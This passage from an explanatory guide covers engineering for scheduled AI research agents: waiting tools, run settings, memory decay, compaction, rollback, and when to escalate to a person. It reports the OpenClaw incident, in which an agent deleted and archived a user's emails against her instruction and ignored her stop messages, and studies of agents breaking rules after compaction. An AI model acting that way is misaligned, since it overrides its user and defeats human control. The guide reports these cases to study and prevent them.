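An agent may also have to wait in the middle of a run. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 100 tasks on ten imitation websites, such as applying for a job when a suitable one appears. In 20 of the tasks, the expected event never happens, and the agent has to keep waiting until the end.

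Researchers compared an ordinary sleep tool with a tool called wait_for. With wait_for, the agent describes what it is waiting for and sets a maximum wait. The tool compares the page's text with an earlier copy about once a second, and calls the model to check the condition only if the text has changed.

When tasks lasted up to 40 minutes, GPT-5.4 solved 69 with wait_for and 56 with the sleep tool. The median cost per task was $0.48 with wait_for and $4.65 with the sleep tool. In the shorter tests, agents with the sleep tool often slept for only five or ten seconds, and the model had to reread the situation each time they woke. Most of their failures in the 40-minute version came from giving up before the event happened.

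In the standard ten-minute version, GPT-5.4 solved 92% of the tasks that required only watching when it used the wait_for tool, compared with 76% with the sleep tool. It did worse with wait_for on tasks that also required actions, such as opening messages to look for an attachment, solving 50% compared with 60% with the sleep tool. The wait_for tool compares the text of one page, so it can't detect something that only appears after a click.

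The drug review avoids most of this expense because its agents are inactive between runs. If a trial registry is down for an hour, the agent should save its progress and schedule another attempt, because retrying every ten seconds would mostly waste tokens.

Deciding when an agent should run may not require a language model. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, trained a small model on records of people's computer use, such as which files and web pages they opened. The model takes about 11 milliseconds to decide whether an assistant should offer help. It was better at ranking moments that called for help above those that didn't than any language model they tested.

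Adding this controller improved the suggestions of all 14 language models tested, by an average of 16.7 points on a combined measure of precision and recall. Better timing seems to account for only a small part of that gain, because the average fell by 3.2 points when the researchers kept the rest of the system but ran the language model at every event. The controller also picks out the relevant files and pages, which probably helps more.

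The tests covered desktop assistants, which may have to decide hundreds of times an hour. The review gets 50 papers a week, and an ordinary database query can find them. Training a special model for this would be a waste of effort.

Any watcher needs a fallback in case it misses a change. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) describes a watcher that wakes an agent when the screen changes, or after a maximum waiting time if it detects no change. In the drug review, the weekly run can be the fallback. If a retraction email never arrives, the Monday search can check the 300 papers for retractions and find the missed one a few days late.

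### Settings to fix in advance

OpenAI's *Set up scheduled tasks* recommends running a task by hand and refining the result before scheduling the task. The editor should do this several times because repeated runs vary so much. The editor should also settle seven things before the first unattended run.

The agents run once a week, and again when a retraction notice arrives. They may add single runs for events with known dates, such as the trial results due in March.

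Each run also needs a deadline. GitHub stops an agent after 20 minutes by default, which may be too short for 50 papers and three specialists. If the review isn't finished by noon on Monday, the harness could stop the run and mark the week as incomplete.

Each run should have its own budget within the yearly one. With a yearly budget alone, one wasteful run in January could leave the review with no money for searches in autumn. On the popularity task in ReLiveGym, Claude Haiku 4.5 running on a timetable ran out of money after an average of 23% of the month.

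An overlap rule decides what happens when a run is due while another is still going. These rules differ between products and sometimes within one service. Cloudflare prevents overlaps for tasks that repeat at a fixed interval, but not for those on a cron schedule. In the review, a second run should wait for the first to finish. GitHub can also skip a run if an earlier report is still open. Skipping a search for that reason would be a mistake because it could miss papers, but it makes sense to stop drafting new changes while the editor is away and 24 earlier drafts are waiting.

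If a run fails, the harness could retry once after an hour. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of failing, the review will miss a week about once every eight years. In practice, failures are often related. An expired password, for example, will stop both attempts. The harness should notify the editor after the second failure, and a run that never starts needs a separate alarm.

An end date means that someone has to decide whether the review should continue, and that the review doesn't keep permissions it no longer needs. GitHub's setting for this accepts either a calendar date or a period such as seven days. A calendar date is clearer, because GitHub's documentation is inconsistent about when the period starts. According to its trigger page, the period starts when the workflow is compiled, so every recompilation extends it. An example on its rate-limiting page counts from the trigger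 instead.

Finally, the editor has to decide who may change the schedule. On GitHub, edits to an agent's instructions take effect at the next run, but changes to triggers and permissions require someone to recompile the workflow. The editor would need to be an administrator or maintainer to use GitHub's command for disabling all agentic workflows at once. As in ReLiveGym's timetable, the agents should be able to add a run within the budget but not delay or remove the Monday search.

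## Keeping the research record accurate from one run to the next

Every Monday, the drug review's agents start from the claims, sources, decisions, rejected ideas and standing instructions that earlier runs saved. Even if an agent stored all of this correctly, a later run can still rely on false information.

### What decays, and how

A claim becomes stale if nobody updates it when the evidence changes. Rewriting can also change a claim's meaning without any new evidence. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) tracked stored notes as language models repeatedly rewrote them. In one case, a note about a woman's plan for an academy became a statement that she "is actively building" it. In the same way, the drug review could come to present a planned trial in older patients as existing evidence about them.

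The researchers also tested three models on questions that depended on a stored note. Replacing the correct note with a distorted one raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points, and removing the note raised it by 93 to more than 99. A distorted note is probably harder to spot than a missing one because the record looks complete.

Sources also change. When a journal article replaces a preprint, or the publisher issues a correction, the claim may rest on a passage that no longer exists.

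Research records tend to keep decisions without the reasons for them. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) includes a prompt for writing summary rules, with an instruction to drop how a conclusion was reached once the conclusion is on record. This saves space, but agents need the reasons to keep a review up to date. Suppose the editor gave a trial a low rating because a third of its patients dropped out. If the record keeps only the rating, the agents can't tell that a follow-up study of those patients should change the rating.

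Agents that lose track of rejected ideas will propose them again. *T1* (2026), a report on training agents for long tasks, describes a training campaign in which 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed, so the software kept only a short fragment of the history. The agents then repeated finished work, and the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30.

The drug review rejects about 2,340 papers a year, so it needs a line giving the reason for each one. *AgentR* (Samanta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that stores a literature review's search queries and paper assessments in a database. It marks each stage as not started, in progress, completed or failed, so people can resume an interrupted review. The model's jobs finished 99.2% of the time, but this doesn't show whether the assessments were right.

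### Standing rules that disappear in compaction

A long run can fill the model's context window. The harness then usually replaces the older part of the working history with a summary, a process called context compaction. If the summary leaves out a standing rule, the agent continues without that rule.

This seems to have happened to Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, in February 2026. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to sort her email. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in another inbox, but not to act until she told it to. That last instruction was a binding condition, a requirement that forbids an action until someone has met it. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reports that the agent trashed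 and archived hundreds of emails anyway and ignored her messages to stop. She had to run to the computer to shut the agent down.

Ahmed (2026) recounts in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that Yue had first tried the agent on a small "toy" inbox. Her real inbox was much larger and triggered compaction. In a post quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she wrote, "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction."

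When Yue asked the agent afterwards whether it remembered the rule, it answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it," which complicates this explanation. But her question restated the rule, so the agent could have given that answer even if compaction had removed the rule from its context. Without a log of that context, the claim that compaction was the cause rests on Yue's account. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) also attributes that explanation to her.

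Controlled tests make her account plausible. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave agents a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, followed by a long stretch of ordinary work. The harness then compacted the history, and a user asked for something the rule forbade. A program checked whether the agent tried to do it. In 1,323 test runs with seven models, no agent broke a rule while the full rule was still in its context. After one compaction, agents broke the rules 30% of the time.

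Whether agents broke a rule depended mainly on whether the summary kept it. They broke 38% of the rules it dropped and none of those it kept. Chen also edited the summaries given to one model, GLM-5.1. The model broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary left it out and never when Chen put it back, so the length of the history wasn't the cause.

These summaries were deliberately short, and they lost more rules as the word limit tightened. They kept 88% of the rules with a 300-word limit but only 23% with a 15-word limit. Repeated compaction also raised the violation rate, which reached 78% after four rounds.

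Compaction raised violations most for rules specific to an organisation, by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 for general safety norms such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Models often follow those general norms without being given a rule. Almost all of the drug review's rules are organisation-specific. For example, a model has no reason to know that it mustn't change a confidence rating without a new study.

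Chen proposes pinning the rules, which means the harness keeps them outside the text it summarises and reinserts them word for word after every compaction. This brought violations back to 0% for all seven models and used about 47 tokens. In a separate test, the agents still completed 99% of the permitted actions.

Saving a rule in a file doesn't pin it, so the harness has to load the file again after compaction. After the incident, OpenClaw wrote Yue's rule into a memory file. Tom's Hardware notes that such files survive compaction, which is true of the copy on disk. But Chen found that compaction raised violations by 45 points when the rule came from a memory entry, because the harness summarised that text along with everything else.

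The drug review can run into this within a single Monday. Five full papers total about 50,000 tokens, and Chen cites reports of compaction starting at as few as 5,000 to 20,000 tokens. So the editor should keep the standing instructions short enough to pin in full.

### State drift

An agent can also act on a stale or incomplete version of a fact, rule or dependency when the current version is in its context. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this state drift. Better search can't fix it, because the agent already has the current information.

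In an August 2026 study, researchers collected failures from existing tests and had language models label the causes. They counted a failure as drift only after ruling out other explanations, such as a missing fact or faulty reasoning. In one test, the prompt contained every fact needed for the answer, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash still failed 36 of 306 questions. Judges from two model families both labeled 16 of those failures as drift, which is 44% of the failures and about 5% of all questions.

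In samples of 200 failures each, drift accounted for 63.5% on shopping tasks, 38.5% on search tasks and 19% on travel planning. These are upper bounds, because human annotators attributed fewer failures to drift than the models did.

Fan and colleagues then built a harder test with 234 artificial conversations in which facts change over many sessions. In one example, a project needs 5 external annotators because it has 1,600 annotators in total. If the total changes later, an agent may still answer 5. An agent updating the drug review would make the same mistake if it added a ninth trial but kept quoting the average of the first eight.

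When given the whole conversation, DeepSeek-V4-Flash got only 15% of the answers right and gave the expected outdated answer 64% of the time. The researchers designed the conversations as traps and tested fairly cheap models, so drift is probably much rarer in ordinary work. Still, giving an agent the complete history doesn't reliably prevent it.

Their own method, StateMem, stores facts as separate, linked units and raised the score to 36%. The largest improvement came from marking old facts as superseded and no longer showing them to the model when it answered. The drug review can easily do the same, and should keep old versions of a claim on file but load only the current one.

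### Eight months of one project's memory

Most of this evidence comes from purpose-built tests. In *Memory as Infrastructure*, Helwig (2026) instead reports on a real project, a research codebase of about 633,000 lines that he had been developing with Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, since January 2026. The work ran for eight months and went through repeated compactions.

He describes four kinds of memory failure. The first is knowledge loss, in which a summary keeps the plan but drops the reasons for it. The second is repeated work. The third is context degradation, in which the harness adds so much loosely related material that readers learn to skip it. The fourth, which he calls silent memory death, happens when the search index or another part of the memory system stops working but everyone still trusts it.

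One case suggests that storing information isn't enough to prevent repeated work. In three sessions in a row, the agent proposed building a subsystem that already existed, although the design documents were in its context each time. The problem stopped after Helwig added automatic warnings and required the agent to consult an inventory before proposing anything new. He can't tell which of the two helped. In the drug review, the harness could compare each proposed change with the list of rejected ones before the change reaches the editor.

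The list needs review. Helwig's software picked out 340 apparent decisions and dead ends from the transcripts, but only 106 remained after a later review, so an unreviewed list would have been mostly noise.

A health check runs at the start of every session to catch silent failures. It makes 11 checks and prints one line, which either confirms that everything works or identifies the fault and how to fix it. The checks cover whether the stored material is up to date, the files are intact, background programs ran when they should have, and a test request to the search system succeeds. Ordinary code determines every result, so no model has to assess its own memory.

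Helwig recorded 78,933 operations by these background programs and 85 failures, or about one in 930. The count covers only 2 July to 30 August, because he had no such log before July. All but one of the failures fell in the first three weeks, and many came from ordinary software bugs, such as a Windows text-encoding problem.

He reports that none of the 85 failures was silent, but a failure that left no trace wouldn't be in the count. He acknowledges a few ways this could happen, including a crash before the program writes its log entry. An operation can also succeed and return a false statement. The failure rate therefore measures how well the software ran, not how accurate the stored material was.

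The results also come from just one project with one person, and there was no comparison period without the memory system. Helwig reports on his own work, and the agent that helped run the system also helped write the paper. Helwig didn't measure how much time or how many tokens the system used. He has published a plan for tests with parts of the system switched off, which would be more informative.

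The health check is still worth copying because it takes little effort. Before Monday's run, a short program could confirm that the number of claims matches the total after the last approved changes, that every claim has a source and a passage, and that the standing instructions match the editor's copy. It could also look up the date of the last successful search and search for a claim known to be in the record. If any of these checks fails, the harness shouldn't start the model.

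### Rewrite as little as possible

The simplest way to update the record is to give the model all 200 claims and ask for a new version, but the model may also alter claims that did not need to change.

Suppose, for illustration, that each rewrite of a claim has a 0.2% chance of corrupting it. After 52 weekly rewrites, the chance that a claim is still intact is 0.998^52, or 90.1%. In a record of 200 claims, about 20 would be wrong after a year.

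If the agents rewrite only the roughly 12 claims with proposed changes each week, they make 624 rewrites a year instead of 10,400. The expected number of corrupted claims falls to 624 × 0.002, or about 1.2 a year. These errors are also easier to find, because the editor is already checking the claims with proposed changes but not the other 188.

Experiments suggest the real rate could be higher. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had 19 models edit documents from 52 fields and then reverse each edit, so a perfect model would end up with the original document. After 20 edits, the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had lost or corrupted 25% of the content on average.

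Spread evenly, that is about 1.4% per edit, or seven times the assumed rate. At that rate, rewriting the whole drug review every week would corrupt more than half of its claims in a year, compared with about 9 claims if the agents rewrote only those with proposed changes. These numbers are probably too high for a literature review, because the test used much heavier edits, such as splitting an accounting ledger into several files and merging them again, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

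Four of the models scored 6 points lower on average when given basic tools for reading and writing files and running code. They still tended to write out files instead of using code for precise edits. An instruction to change only what is necessary may therefore not be enough. The harness should accept changes one claim at a time, compare the rest of the record with the previous version, and reject the update if any claim outside the list of proposed changes has changed.

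Repeated summarising causes similar damage. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 turn correct solutions to visual puzzles into general lessons and keep revising those lessons. On 33 puzzles that it could solve without lessons, the model's average accuracy was 58.5% without them, 55.1% with lessons after one round of revision, and 38.5% after ten.

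On a smaller set of puzzles, a model that wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once didn't get worse, which suggests that repeated rewriting was the cause. One problem was that lessons lost the conditions under which they applied. Puzzles are very different from medicine, but a claim about "adults under 75" could easily lose its age limit in the same way. Agents that kept the original solutions did about as well as those that summarised them, and sometimes better. If the editor wants a summary of the review, an agent should write it from the current claims each time, never from last week's summary.

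### A format for one claim

The agents can change one claim at a time only if each claim is a separate entry that makes sense by itself. The entry should also show the source, passage and date behind the claim, and which agent or person entered it. The table shows one possible format, with an invented claim from the drug review.

| Field | Example: claim 87 | Why the agents need it |
|---|---|---|
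| Text | In adults under 75, the drug reduced hospital admissions over 12 months compared with placebo. | It includes the conditions, so they can't get lost elsewhere |
| Supporting passage | "41 of 412 patients on the drug and 63 of 409 on placebo were admitted" (p. 6) | The source checker can compare it with the text |
| Source version | Trial 12, journal article of 3 March 2025; replaces the preprint | The numbers may differ between versions |
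| Last checked | 5 October 2026: passage unchanged, no retraction | Old checks stand out |
| Confidence | Moderate: one trial with 821 patients | A new trial may remove the reason for doubt |
| Dependent claims | 112 and 140 | The agents know what to recheck if this claim changes |
| Changed by | Statistics agent, 8 June 2026; editor approved on 10 June | Someone can ask why |

Each claim needs a number that never changes, even if the claim is reworded, and a status such as current, superseded or needs recheck. "Last checked" should mean that an agent opened the source on that date. If every run updates the date automatically, readers can't tell when the source was last checked.

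Ding and colleagues would also record whether each stored item is evidence, a preference, a policy or a commitment to act. This could prevent an agent from later treating a sentence copied from a paper as an instruction.

Formats like this also work at a much larger scale. *Large Knowledge Model* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a database of about 1.4 billion claims extracted from scientific papers. Each claim is self-contained and links to its premises, conditions and source. When a new paper arrives, the system adds or connects claims without rewriting existing ones, so the amount of work depends on the length of the paper, not the size of the database.

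An entry can be wrong from the start, even if it is stored well. Huang and colleagues checked 3,904 items from 100 papers and confirmed errors in 0.97%. In many of these, a correct number was recorded under the wrong item, or the direction of an effect was reversed. Experts reviewed only the items that a language model had flagged, so the true rate may be higher. At 0.97%, about 6 of the drug review's 624 yearly changes would be wrong before any rewriting, unless the source checker or the editor caught them.

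### Logs and rollback

An append-only log is a file that agents can add entries to but can't otherwise change. For the drug review, each entry would contain the old and new versions of a claim, the reason for the change, the run and agent responsible, and a list of the stored material the agent used. Software can rebuild the record as it stood on any date by replaying the entries up to that point. A year of changes would still make a small file.

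The log also allows rollback, or restoring an earlier state after an error. Ding and colleagues call rollback "the rarest capability" in their survey, because researchers have focused much more on storing and finding information than on repairing it.

In week one, the screening agent wrongly noted that a new trial was a duplicate. If the editor discovers this in week five, restoring the week-one record would also discard about 48 later changes, most of them probably fine. It would be better to add an entry that withdraws the note, then search the log for every decision that relied on it. The agents would find the follow-up paper they skipped and the claim they rated too highly, and could propose corrections for those alone.

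This works only if the log contains what each agent read as well as what it wrote. Otherwise, someone would have to guess which decisions the note affected. Rollback also changes only the record, so if the wrong rating has already appeared in the published review, the editor has to issue a correction.

### When a trial is retracted

Handling a retraction requires all of this at once, and ordinary reviews do it badly. *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* identified 1,330 retracted trials and found 847 systematic reviews that had included their data. It also recalculated 3,902 meta-analyses, which pool the results of several trials, after removing the retracted trials.

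*Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (2026) reports that the direction of the effect changed in 8.4% of the meta-analyses and statistical significance changed in 16%. Evidence from the distorted reviews had reached 157 clinical guideline documents. Only 5% of the reviews were corrected after a retraction.

When a retraction notice starts a run of the drug review, the agents mark the trial as retracted and find the claims that cite it. Those claims get the status "needs recheck" and stay visible with a warning. The statistics agent then recalculates the results without the trial, and the lead agent drafts the changes for the editor.

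The remaining problem is how far to follow the links. Suppose the retracted trial directly supports four claims, and six others depend on those. If the agents flag all ten, checking them at ten minutes each will take up most of the editor's two hours for the week. Many of the ten may be unaffected, for example because they also rest on five other trials.

Fan and colleagues had this problem with StateMem, which automatically flags facts that depend on a changed one. The flags helped with some questions, but on others they led the model to discard answers that were still correct. DeepSeek scored slightly higher overall without them (37.3% compared with 36.3%). The agents should therefore check a flagged claim before changing it. They can recalculate the four direct claims first. If only one changes, they need to follow only the links from that one.

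If a claim's only source is retracted, the agents should keep the claim on file, mark it as unsupported and record the retraction as the reason. If they delete it, a later run may find the same result in an older article and add it again. Some of the review's 300 papers may also be systematic reviews that included the retracted trial. The agents can find these only if they stored the list of trials in each one.

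## When the lead agent should call a specialist or a person

After a retraction, the lead agent in the drug review may have ten flagged claims. It can settle each claim itself, pass it to a specialist agent, or ask the editor. It can use specialists only because the example includes three of them, and a single agent could perhaps do the whole job.

### One agent or several

In June 2025, two AI companies published opposite advice within days of each other. Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent splits up a question and several other agents search in parallel, and reported that it did much better than a single agent on the company's internal tests. Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, advised developers against such designs. It argued that agents that can't see each other's work make conflicting decisions, and recommended using one agent with one continuous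 history.

The disagreement came partly from the kind of work, since searches can often run separately but pieces of a program have to fit together. Anthropic's design was also expensive. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) cites Anthropic's figure that it used 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

Kim and colleagues then ran a much broader comparison of 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, giving each arrangement the same tools and computing budget. On financial analysis, a lead agent with subordinates scored 0.631, which was 81% higher than a single agent's 0.349. On a planning task from the game Minecraft, every multi-agent arrangement did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent because the agents did unnecessary work. In the logs, one agent looked up a recipe, a second checked an inventory that all of them could already see, and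 only the third did anything necessary.

The task closest to a literature search was finding information across many web pages. On that task, a lead agent with subordinates, which is how the drug review works, did about as well as a single agent (+0.2%). Agents that discussed their findings did 9% better than a single agent, and agents that worked separately and had their answers merged without checking did 35% worse.

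This study also found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent solved more than 45% of a task. Newer models pass that mark on more tasks, so if the pattern holds, the case for using several agents has weakened since 2025. The study reports that errors were "amplified" 17.2 times when agents worked separately and 4.4 times under a lead agent. These figures estimate the extra work caused by failed coordination. The share of tasks that failed rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3.

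Many older comparisons were also unfair to the single agent. Five agents that debate for two rounds make ten model calls, but researchers often compared them with one agent that answered once. A fairer comparison lets the single agent answer several times and takes its most common answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which several agents beat a single answer. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single agent also answered several times. In one of the studies, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate 71.5%, and a vote over five answers 74.7%.

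Voting works best when answers are short enough to count. You can't take a majority vote over five differently worded conclusions about a drug, so the audit is more informative about screening and data extraction than about synthesis.

Results from smaller studies are just as mixed. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) compared seven arrangements on ten benchmarks using GPT-4.1 and found gains on some tasks and losses on others. In *A Hybrid Agentic AI Framework for Intelligent Supply Chain Analytics* (2026), a single agent scored slightly higher than several agents (0.932 compared with 0.904) when both used a reasoning model. But the single agent used more than three times as many input tokens, because its prompt had to contain the instructions for every role. Dividing the work can therefore either save or waste money.

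### The cost of long contexts and the cost of handoffs

Anchan and Sen offer an explanation for these contradictory results in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (October 2026). An agent makes more mistakes as its context fills up, which they call the attention tax. A fresh agent avoids this but has to start from a summary that may be incomplete, which they call the handoff tax. Dividing a task helps only when it reduces the attention tax by more than it adds in handoff tax.

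Their example is an agent that works through a ledger one transaction at a time, keeping a running balance. They measure risk on a logarithmic scale so that the risks of successive steps can be added. On this scale, 0.02 is about a 2% chance of failure. Each transaction adds 400 tokens to the context, which raises the risk of every later step by 0.002. A handoff adds 0.02, plus 0.0015 because the new agent has to read a 300-token note.

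For a ledger with n transactions, the added risk to a single agent is 0.002 + 0.004 + 0.006 and so on, or 0.001 × n × (n − 1) in total. If a fresh agent takes over after every transaction, the n − 1 handoffs add a risk of 0.0215 × (n − 1). This is lower than the single agent's added risk when 0.001 × n is more than 0.0215, which means from 22 transactions on. But handing off after every transaction is too frequent. With these numbers, the best share for each agent is √(2 × 0.02 / 0.002), or between four and five transactions.

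If an agent's accuracy doesn't fall as its context grows, handing work to another agent gains nothing, and every handoff is a net loss. Some theoretical papers assume this when they conclude that a single agent is best, while papers that favor multiple agents leave out the losses from handoffs.

Anchan and Sen tested the model with gpt-oss-20b, a small language model that OpenAI lets anyone download. A single agent failed on 2.7% of transactions when its context was under 2,000 tokens and on 71% when it was above 36,000. From this rise in failures and a separate test of handoffs, they calculated that fresh agents handling five transactions each should do better than a single agent from a depth of 10 transactions. They then compared the two systems on 100 ledgers of each length.

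| Transactions in the ledger | Single agent: correct final balance | Fresh agent every five transactions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

Dividing the work gave better results every time, as predicted, but the system still got only 10% of the accounts right, which is too few to rely on. The evidence is weaker for the exact ledger length at which dividing the work starts to help. None of the ledgers was short enough to test it, the uncertainty range runs from 6 to 27 transactions, and the estimated loss from handoffs is so imprecise that it could be zero. Anchan and Sen also chose some details of the analysis after the runs had finished.

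In another test, they put irrelevant text in front of arithmetic problems. The same model's calculations were about as accurate with 63,000 tokens in the context as with 107, but the share of answers that left out a required final line rose from zero to 25.5%. A long context can apparently make an agent worse at following instructions before it affects the agent's reasoning.

If the slope from the ledger example applied to the drug review, a fresh start would be worthwhile as early as the second 10,000-token paper, but if the curve were flat, it would never be worthwhile. The editor can find out which is closer to the truth by having an agent extract data from the same trial twice, once without reading any other trials first and once after reading four others.

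Anchan and Sen note, however, that a single agent can get the same benefit of a fresh start by clearing its context between independent pieces of work. Extracting data from one trial rarely depends on the other four, so clearing the context between trials would lose little. The review therefore needs separate specialists only where the tools differ, as with the statistics agent, or where a draft benefits from a checker that hasn't seen the reasoning behind it.

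### A rule for escalating

Suppose the lead agent has drafted a change and there is a probability p that it is wrong. A wrong change causes a loss L. Asking someone to check it costs c, and the checker catches a share d of the errors. The expected costs are:

- **Handling it alone:** pL
- **Escalating:** c + p(1 − d)L

Escalating is cheaper when pdL is greater than c, or when p is greater than c / (dL).

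For the drug review, suppose each wrong change costs $1,000. A specialist agent costs $2 and catches 80% of errors. The editor costs $20 (ten minutes at $120 an hour) and catches 90%. The specialist is worth calling when p, the probability that a change is wrong, is above 2 / (0.8 × 1,000), or 0.25%.

The lead agent should send a case to the editor only when the editor's expected cost is lower than both the specialist's and its own. The specialist's expected cost is 2 + 200p and the editor's is 20 + 100p, so the editor's is lower than the specialist's when p is above 18%. The lead agent keeps cases where p is below 0.25%, sends those between 0.25% and 18% to the specialist, and sends the rest to the editor.

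But the specialist may have the same blind spots as the lead agent, especially if both use the same model. Anchan and Sen represent this by multiplying the checker's catch rate by the fraction of errors whose cause it doesn't share. If the specialist would normally catch 80% of errors but shares the cause of half of them, d falls to 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. The specialist's expected cost becomes 2 + 600p, and the editor is now cheaper when p is above 18 / 500, or 3.6%.

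| Chance of error | Lead agent alone | Specialist, d = 0.8 | Specialist, d = 0.4 | Editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1.00 | $2.20 | $2.60 | $20.10 |
| 1% | $10 | $4 | $8 | $21 |
| 7% | $70 | $16 | $44 | $27 |
| 30% | $300 | $62 | $182 | $50 |

The 7% row matters most in practice because the review system otto-SR got 6.9% of its extracted data points wrong. If the drug review's agents are about as accurate, an ordinary extraction should go to the specialist when d is 0.8 and to the editor when d is 0.4. At 12 changes a week, the specialist's checks would cost $24, while the editor's would take up the editor's entire two hours. The editor should therefore find out how many errors the specialist catches before worrying about the lead agent's confidence.

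The decision also depends on the size of the loss. If a mistake, such as a wrong page number, would cost only $100, it is worth calling the specialist when the chance of a mistake is above 2.5%, but it is never worth calling the editor. If the editor already has more cases than they have time to review, ten minutes of their time is worth more than $20.

The rule assumes that checkers never turn a correct change into a wrong one. It also allows only one checker per case, although a case can go to both. If the specialist and the editor miss errors independently, using both costs 22 + 20p. This is cheaper than the specialist alone when p is above 11%, and cheaper than the editor alone when p is above 2.5%, so at these prices the specialist should always look first. Using both helps less if they tend to miss the same errors.

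These ideas predate language models. In research on classification with a reject option, a program may decline to answer when it is too unsure. Work on learning to defer also passes the declined cases to an expert, and trains the program and the deferral rule together. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) apply the idea to language models in *Act or Escalate?* and assume that the person asked is always right. With the prices above, their version sends a case to the editor when p exceeds 2%.

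In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) considers an agent that can hand over to a stronger one partway through a task. The stronger agent starts again and is right with a fixed probability q, so it may replace a correct answer with a wrong one. At the end of its work, the weaker agent should hand over if its chance of being right is below q − c/L, where c is the cost of the handover and L is the loss from a wrong answer. If an expert is right 95% of the time and costs $20, and a wrong answer costs $1,000, this threshold is 93%, so the agent's chance of being wrong must be above 7%. Asking someone to redo the work is therefore harder to justify than asking the same person to check it.

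### Where the probability comes from

The formula is easy, but finding p is much harder. Shaikh shows mathematically that the extra cost of wrong decisions depends on how well the agent's estimate matches its real success rate. Improving that estimate matters more than using a cleverer rule for routing cases, and the worst cases are when the agent is confident but wrong. The evidence is mostly proofs and simulations, plus a small test in which a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model could hand work over to a 7-billion-parameter one.

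#### The agent's own confidence

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight models predict hotel cancellations, loan approvals, toxic comments and film preferences. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate. The researchers first measured how often each model escalated when told how accurate a prediction was likely to be. They then withheld that information and inferred each model's apparent confidence from its choices.

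The models were overconfident in 66% of the combinations of model and condition. Their average confidence ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini's confidence averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%. An editor who compared only those averages would miss that, depending on the condition, its confidence ranged from 38 points too low on loans to 27 points too high on toxic comments.

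The models also differed in the accuracy at which they switched from escalating to acting. GPT-5-mini was as likely to act as to escalate at about 53% accuracy, while the smaller GPT-5-nano reached that point at 91%. Size didn't predict the threshold in the other model families either, so replacing one model with another can change how many cases reach the editor even if nobody changes the instructions.

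Telling the models how much worse an error was than an escalation helped somewhat. Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice 62% of the time at first, and 79% when it was told that an error was four times as bad as an escalation and was also allowed to reason at length. After training on worked examples of the calculation, it was right essentially every time. But when the researchers removed the accuracy figure from the prompt, the trained model produced a made-up one, and its score fell to about 84%.

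The harness should therefore do the arithmetic. The thresholds in the drug review also require more precise confidence estimates than a model can give. An agent gets sent to the specialist whether it reports being 95% or 99% sure.

#### Disagreement between attempts

The harness can run the same extraction several times and escalate when the answers differ. This check doesn't rely on the agent's assessment of its own accuracy, but it misses mistakes that are the same in every run.

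If each attempt were wrong 5.5% of the time and the errors were independent, the majority of five attempts would be wrong only 0.15% of the time, low enough to skip the specialist. Anchan and Sen use an illustrative correlation of 0.12 between attempts. In their simplest model of shared errors, the majority would then be wrong about 0.8% of the time, and even an unlimited number of attempts couldn't reduce that below 0.7%. Other patterns of shared error with the same correlation could leave the error rate as high as 3.1%.

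Agreement between five copies of one model is a poor reason to skip a check. Models from different companies may help, but they can still misread the same ambiguous table.

#### Failed checks and past cases

Ordinary code can test whether the numbers in a draft appear in the cited passage and whether the percentages match the patient counts. Suppose 7% of drafts are wrong, and the test fails for 80% of the wrong drafts and 5% of the correct ones. A draft that fails then has about a 55% chance of being wrong, so it should go to the editor. A draft that passes has a 1.6% chance of being wrong, so the specialist can handle it. About one of the week's 12 changes would fail, which is few enough for the editor to review every failure.

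The other good estimate of p comes from the editor's past decisions. If the editor has rejected 7 of the last 100 changes of one kind, p for the next one is roughly 7%. This works with simple fixed rules, such as sending the editor every change based on a subgroup analysis because those have often been wrong.

There won't soon be enough past cases to show that the lead agent should work alone. If an agent makes no mistakes in n cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.25% therefore takes about 1,200 cases without a mistake, which is nearly two years of work at the review's 624 changes a year. Until then, the source checker should check every change, which costs $24 a week.

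### Whether agents know when to ask

An agent may need to escalate because it is unsure of an answer or because it lacks information only a person has. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers, cites a test in which models tended to make up plausible values for missing details instead of asking about them. In the drug review, an agent might assume that "one year" means 12 months after treatment began when the trial counted from the end of treatment.

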